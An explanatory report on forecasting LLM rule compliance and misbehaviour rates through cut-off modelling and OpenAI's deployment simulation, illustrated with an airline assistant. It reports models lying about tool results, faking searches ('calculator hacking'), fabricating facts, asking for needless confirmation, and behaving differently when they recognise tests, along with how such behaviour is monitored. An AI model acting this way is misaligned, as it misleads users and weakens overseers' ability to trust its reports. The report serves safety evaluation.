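The statistical model gives each case a number z between 0 and 1. With logit(z) = log(z/(1 − z)), the chance of a yes to prompt j is

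Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)))), with βⱼ > 0.

A higher z therefore always makes a yes more likely. The test has three steps.

1. Use about 80% of the cases to estimate αⱼ and βⱼ for each prompt.
2. For each remaining case, estimate z from some of the model's responses, such as its three probability judgements.
3. Use z to predict the responses left out, such as the 13 decisions.

For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. For the best models, asking for a single probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other responses.

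A harder test removed the separate estimates for each prompt. Smolin and Wilder assumed that the chance of a yes depends only on how far z is above or below the stated cut-off t:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β(logit(z) − logit(t)).

α and β were estimated in two domains and used to predict decisions in the third. Some tests also held out one way of presenting the rule. For the most capable models, the predicted ordering was still almost perfect, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Accuracy fell much further for weaker models.

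The fitted curves also measure compliance. A model that follows a 10% cut-off should switch from mostly no to mostly yes when z is about 10%. Among the three models that Smolin and Wilder plot, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the stated cut-offs, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to say yes when the decision was framed as a bet. This resembles the wording effects in WISE, except that here the effect largely disappeared in the strongest model.

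### Why these predictions carried over

This is evidence of regularity across settings, but it concerns a different question from IFBench. Even in the new domain, the forecaster already had the model's other responses to the same case. A model's decision about a patient at a 10% cut-off is fairly easy to predict from its decisions at 5% and 20%. Smolin and Wilder did not forecast how often a model would comply in a domain where nobody had run it.

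The decisions also all depend on how likely one event is, so a single number can summarise the information the model needs. IFBench's constraints, such as writing every fifth word in French or keeping a ratio of statements to questions, have no such number in common. This may also help explain why Blandfort and Pawar's newly written scenarios, which often lacked the pressure in the originals, were such poor predictors.

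Smolin and Wilder also excluded some failures to follow instructions. They kept a case only if a program could read all 16 of the model's responses, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If about 3% of responses were unreadable, that would be enough to remove this many cases. The strongest models lost almost no cases, so the exclusions matter mainly for the weaker ones.

Even a coherent model can reach different conclusions on different runs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then sampled several probability judgements after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in those judgements came from differences in the reasoning. Observed responses generally predicted other responses better when both followed the same reasoning, so one run predicts the next only imperfectly.

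More capable models tended to make more predictable decisions in this study, but nine models and three domains are a small sample. Smolin and Wilder ranked the models by Artificial Analysis's capability index, and the ranking on that company's Intelligence Index did not match the one on IFBench. A more capable model may apply a stated cut-off more faithfully but be worse at following an unfamiliar formatting rule.

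The airline could use this approach for a rule with a cut-off, such as passing a refund claim to a human if the chance of fraud is at least 10%. It could test the assistant with several cut-offs and, if the decisions follow a consistent curve, use that curve to predict decisions at a new cut-off. For the confirmation rule, it would first have to find a quantity that predicts when the assistant goes ahead with a change. One candidate is how clearly the customer agrees, which the airline could test with replies ranging from "yes, please change it" to "sure, whatever".

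## Forecasting rates in real use by simulating deployment

Suppose the airline is about to switch its assistant to a new model and wants to know how often that model will break the confirmation rule. It can use deployment simulation, which starts from logs of real conversations with the current assistant. The airline cuts each conversation off just before one of the assistant's replies, has the new model write that reply, and counts the violations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested this method on conversations with the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

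### The five steps

1. Sample past conversations. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Regenerate the next reply. Let the new model answer that message, in conditions as close as possible to the real service.
3. Audit the new replies. Search them automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
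4. Forecast. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and calculate the share of the new replies that it flags.
5. Remeasure after release. Run the same graders on the new model's real replies, and compare the results with the forecasts.

Because the test prompts come from real use in their real proportions, the forecast needs no reweighting unless users start asking for different things.

Sampling messages gives a failure rate per reply, in which long conversations count more than short ones. If 0.1% of the assistant's replies break a rule and conversations average ten replies, up to 1% of conversations will contain a violation.

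### What the graders counted

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour and used another OpenAI model, GPT-5, to grade the replies. Eleven categories cover harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as harassment and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include inventing facts, lying about the results of tools, and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

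The study measured how often the model broke OpenAI's rules, not how often it obeyed users' instructions. In some categories, the model breaks the rules by obeying the user, for example by helping with a crime. Another category, "confirmation hacking", counts replies that ask for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. An airline assistant that perfectly followed the airline's rule by confirming every trivial step would do badly in this category.

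The five steps would work just as well with a different grader. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, states that the method could apply to any property of a model's behaviour in deployment. The airline would use its own check for the confirmation rule as the grader. Obedience to users is harder to grade because each user gives different instructions, which the grader has to find before it can judge the reply.

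Measuring instruction failures may also take far fewer replies than the study needed. The misbehaviours in the study mostly occurred between 2 and 320 times per 100,000 replies, so measuring them took hundreds of thousands of conversations. If the airline's assistant breaks the rule 5% of the time, 2,000 independent replies would be enough to estimate that rate with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

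### Data and blinding

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, with personal identifiers removed. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the versions that reason before they answer.

Williams and colleagues made forecasts for three releases. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the real rates were already available. For GPT-5.4, they registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026. They improved the simulation after the model's release and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

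Two of the comparison figures were wrong, which the team found only after seeing the outcomes. One was GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which the registration listed as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. This made the simulation look better than it was. The results below use the corrected figures.

### Direction of change

A developer may first want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test made from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine categories of disallowed content across the three releases, or 27 changes in all.

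In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, which that test never elicited from any model, so it couldn't predict an increase or a decrease. Across all 27 cases, the simulation got the direction right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

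The 92% covers only rates that turned out to change a lot, and a developer can't know in advance which those will be. It's more useful to know how often the simulation gets the direction right when it forecasts a large change. In the published rates, it forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and the direction was right in ten of those 12. That is still a good result, but the sample is small.

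### How close the rates were

Williams and colleagues measure how far a forecast is from the real rate with the multiplicative error, the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast. An error of 1 means the forecast was exact, and an error of 2 means it was double or half the actual rate. A rate of zero would make the error infinite, so they add 0.5 to every count of failures and 1 to every count of replies before dividing. Zero failures in 200,000 replies then counts as a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

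Here are six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rate as GPT-5.2.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Forecast error | Error if no change assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
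| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 21. In 700,000 replies, that is the difference between about 12 cases and about 246. The simulation also forecast a large fall in the rate, but the rate more than tripled.

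A multiplicative error doesn't indicate how many users a mistake affects. The forecast for fabricated facts was off by a factor of only 2.5, but it missed 195 cases per 100,000 replies, compared with 33.5 for calculator hacking.

According to OpenAI's summary, the median error for all the forecasts was 1.5, and errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger. On a logarithmic scale, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the 60 pairs of category and release. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

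### Did the simulation beat the old rates?

Before seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues committed to comparing the simulation's forecast with a forecast of no change by their average log loss. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. To test whether the simulation was better, they reversed the sign of the difference between the two losses in every possible combination of categories. If neither method is better, each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. About 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did (p = 0.66), so the test does not support the claim that simulation beats assuming no change.

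The test covered only 20 categories of misbehaviour, and the average loss depended heavily on a few common ones, so the test could easily miss a real advantage. If fabricated facts had been excluded, the simulation would have had the lower average loss.

The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This contrast is partly due to how the categories were divided, because assuming no change always gives an error of at least 1.5 in the first group and less than 1.5 in the second.

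Williams and colleagues also turned the Challenging Prompts scores into forecasts. For each category, they fitted a line relating the log of the test score to the log of the real rate, using only the three earlier models. The simulation had a lower loss than these forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, they had corrected the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmatory. A line fitted to three points is also a weak baseline. For non-violent crime, it forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4.

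The current assistant's failure rate is therefore a good forecast of the new model's rate for the airline. Measuring it takes no extra work, and a simulation is unlikely to be more accurate if the new model behaves much like the old one. The simulation is more useful as a warning that a particular rate may change.

### Finding a new kind of failure

Forecasters can't predict a failure from the previous rate if no earlier model had it. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have found it before release. However, this evidence covers only one fairly common behaviour, and they ran the audit after they knew what the model had done.

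The forecast for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. An audit of the real conversations found none. The threshold depends on the assumption that the audit would detect any behaviour that appears at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations, which nobody has tested directly. At a rate of 0.003%, a behaviour would appear about 20 times on average, and very rarely fewer than ten.

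### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real service, or because users' conversations change after the release. Williams and colleagues separated the two by simulating GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. Let A be GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, B its simulated rate on its own conversations, and C its real rate. Then

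A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

A/C is the forecast divided by the real rate. A/B changes only the conversations, and B/C changes only the environment.

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, and the simulation gives 20 on GPT-5.4's own conversations and 30 on the older conversations. The simulated environment lowers the estimate by a factor of 2 and the older conversations raise it by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

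The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from the real service, and they say they have since fixed this. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median environment error for a simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations was 1.2. (A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and risks.)

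The airline can check its simulation before the new model arrives. It has the current assistant regenerate its replies in logged conversations, then compares the simulated violation rate with the real one. If the assistant breaks the confirmation rule in 2% of the real replies and 4% of the regenerated ones, the simulation must differ from the real service in some important way, for example because its system prompt is missing a line.

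It could also try to cancel the bias by simulating both models and applying the ratio of their rates to the current real rate:

new rate ≈ old real rate × (new simulated rate / old simulated rate).

For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0. The formula therefore gives about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. But for non-violent crime it gives 8.0, further from the observed 11.4 than the direct forecast of 12.0. Over the nine categories of disallowed content, the formula reduces the typical error only from about 1.5 to 1.4. It assumes that the environment distorts both models equally, which may not be true.

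### Drift within one deployment

Real rates also changed while the same model was in service. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, weekly rates varied more within a deployment than they changed from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only for the categories that varied most.

OpenAI updated its system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods. Chance must also explain some of the variation. If the weekly rates for GPT-5.2 came from the study's 200,000 conversations, each week had about 27,000. A misbehaviour with a constant rate of 10 per 100,000 would then average about three cases a week, and the weekly count could easily double or halve.

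Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but this analysis suggests that recent conversations may give better forecasts. An airline forecasting for July should probably give June's conversations more weight than February's. It should also state the period its forecast covers, because a rate that is correct for the first two weeks can be wrong two months later even if the model hasn't changed.

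### Does the model recognise a test?

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises, or reasons, that someone is testing it. Suppose the airline's assistant asks for confirmation 99% of the time when it suspects a test and 90% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in every test conversation but in only 5% of real ones, the airline will measure a rate of 99% in testing, but the rate in real use will be about 90.5%.

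Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 the finished transcript and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. Second, they used a monitoring program to search the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test. Third, they used the program to detect metagaming, OpenAI's term for any reasoning about how someone might grade or supervise the model.

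| Source of the transcript | Detector called it an evaluation | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating to get a higher score | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

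The detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as evaluations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When it labelled a real conversation as an evaluation, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with homework.

The detector's results don't prove that the model behaves differently in tests. The detector answered a direct question about a finished transcript, whereas the model doing the task may never have considered whether it was being tested. Recognising a test may also make no difference. A model can recognise a mathematics competition problem and have no reason to change its answer. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the AIME problems hardly ever mentioned grading or supervision.

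To show that awareness changes compliance, a tester would have to keep the task the same, vary only the signs that it is a test, and compare the compliance rates. Williams and colleagues have weaker evidence. The monitor estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much metagaming had influenced the model's decisions. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the tests for cheating and 0.08 in real conversations. These scores are one model's interpretation of another's written reasoning. OpenAI states in a research post that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. The size of any effect on compliance with ordinary instructions, such as the airline's rule, is still unknown.

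The close match between 5.38% and 5.12% is also less surprising because a simulated transcript is a real conversation with a new final reply. The match shows that the new replies don't add obvious signs of a test. A model might still be able to tell real replies from regenerated ones, since the detector's task was to separate real use from evaluations in general.

Mentions of being tested appeared less often in GPT-5.2's outputs in the simulation than in real use. A reply under the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because models' outputs tend to mention tests after tool errors or other unexpected events, which may occur less often in a simulation that doesn't reproduce the tools realistically.

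### Simulating the tools

An unreleased model tested on the airline's live booking database could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. The test therefore simulates the tools, and their results have to be realistic because the assistant's next step depends on them.

Williams and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.4, invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The model that invented the responses could use four sources of information:

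- the original conversation, so that an identical tool call could return the original result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could safely run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services.

In a test of realism, another copy of GPT-5.4 was shown the real and simulated versions of the same final turn in random order and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the four sources and 49.5% of the time when it used all four, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

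This shows that one particular judge couldn't find the difference, not that the agent misbehaves at the right rate. To test the rate, Williams and colleagues regenerated GPT-5.4's own coding tasks with GPT-5.4, and the misbehaviour rates were roughly within the margins of error of the real ones. This test checks the environment but not a forecast for a new model.

The airline has an advantage here because it owns its main tool, a booking database. It could restore a copy of the database as it stood at each moment in the log and let the new model change the copy. It would then need to invent responses only for outside systems, such as payment services.

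The coding tasks also produced the closest result to a measure of obedience. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a simulation that compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on the same internal coding tasks. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. The behaviours that increased significantly included ignoring users' limits on what kinds of code changes it could make, and taking action when the user had only asked a question. A grader that checks for only those behaviours could help forecast how often a coding agent will obey a user's restrictions. The airline could also compare two models this way before it measures any absolute rate, since both would face the same conversations.

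### Public conversations as a substitute

Because researchers outside OpenAI don't have its logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Its conversations come from people who had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to the release of their chats. The mean multiplicative error for three models was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat simulations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

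Outside researchers usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the mean error for misaligned actions from 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. They found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and the real rates, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a very rare failure from a common one, but not a 1% violation rate from a 5% one.

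The forecasts were worst for six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure must use a different scale from their mean error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misaligned action, since those eight include the six agent-related categories. They also found a significantly higher log loss in those six, so the finding that these forecasts were worse is more reliable than the figure of 37. WildChat contains little agent work, and about 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

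Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models with artificial conversations. For those models, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This supports the ranking but not the forecast rates themselves, because nobody could compare the other companies' rates with real use. The grader may also have favoured other OpenAI models, although an older OpenAI grader, o3, produced nearly the same order.

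Like an outside researcher, an airline launching its first assistant has no logs of the assistant's conversations to work from. General chat datasets such as WildChat would include few customers trying to change a booking. Transcripts of customers' chats with the airline's human agents would probably be a better starting point, though customers may write differently to a machine.

### Forecasts in later system cards

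OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts from the method. The first, in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would not violate the harassment policy. That is a failure rate of 46.6 per 100,000, compared with the 63.4 that Williams and colleagues later observed. If both figures come from the same grader, the forecast was off by a factor of about 1.4, smaller than the 1.7 from the improved simulation. One category is too little evidence to judge the improvements, but it shows how much the choice of simulation software can change a forecast.

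The GPT-5.5 card in April forecast harassment in 56 of every 100,000 replies and warned that some estimates had significant biases. In July, the GPT-5.6 card forecast a rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. It also predicted about as much disallowed content overall from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5, so the drop in the harassment forecast probably reflects a change in measurement more than a change in behaviour.

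The GPT-5.6 card also reports that OpenAI had changed the simulation so much since April that it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use. Such changes undermine the fifth step, which depends on using the same graders before and after release. The airline can avoid this problem by keeping the old grader and running it alongside any new one until the forecast is scored.

The GPT-5.6 forecasts also include tests of whether each change is larger than chance would explain. Two changes passed: a rise of about 40% in sexual content and a fall of about 40% in harmful mental health replies. OpenAI used a 10% significance level for each category and didn't correct for the number of tests. At that level, about one in ten tests would pass on average even if nothing had changed, so at least one of these two changes could easily be noise.

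OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models' results come from the simulation, so the comparison doesn't check simulated rates against real use.

### Traffic that the simulation leaves out

All the real rates come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can recalculate them because the conversations are private. Registering the GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance makes it harder to adjust them after seeing the results, but outsiders still have to trust the company's sampling and graders.

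The tests on ChatGPT conversations also excluded the kind of traffic an airline would generate. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts and all use through the API, the interface through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. They also left out conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The airline therefore shouldn't assume that its own forecasts will have a median error of 1.5. To find out, it would have to forecast at least one change of model and measure the result.

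Old conversations can't represent new uses, such as hotel bookings if only the new assistant offers them. Customers may also react to the new model itself. A confusing reply can lead to a longer and angrier conversation, but the simulation stops after that reply.

In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. It may still help with a rule about the order of events in a conversation. In a cut-off conversation, the old assistant wrote all the earlier replies. If it asked for confirmation every time, the new assistant may do the same, even if it would have skipped the question had it written the earlier replies itself. In a post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI advises that tests should match the length of real tasks. The airline could run some whole conversations with a simulated customer to see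 whether the violation rate rises in later turns.

In these experiments, the method couldn't forecast the rates of failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's summary. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, or using the tail methods that Jones and colleagues developed. Neither approach would help with a failure that depends on a feature the old assistant didn't have.
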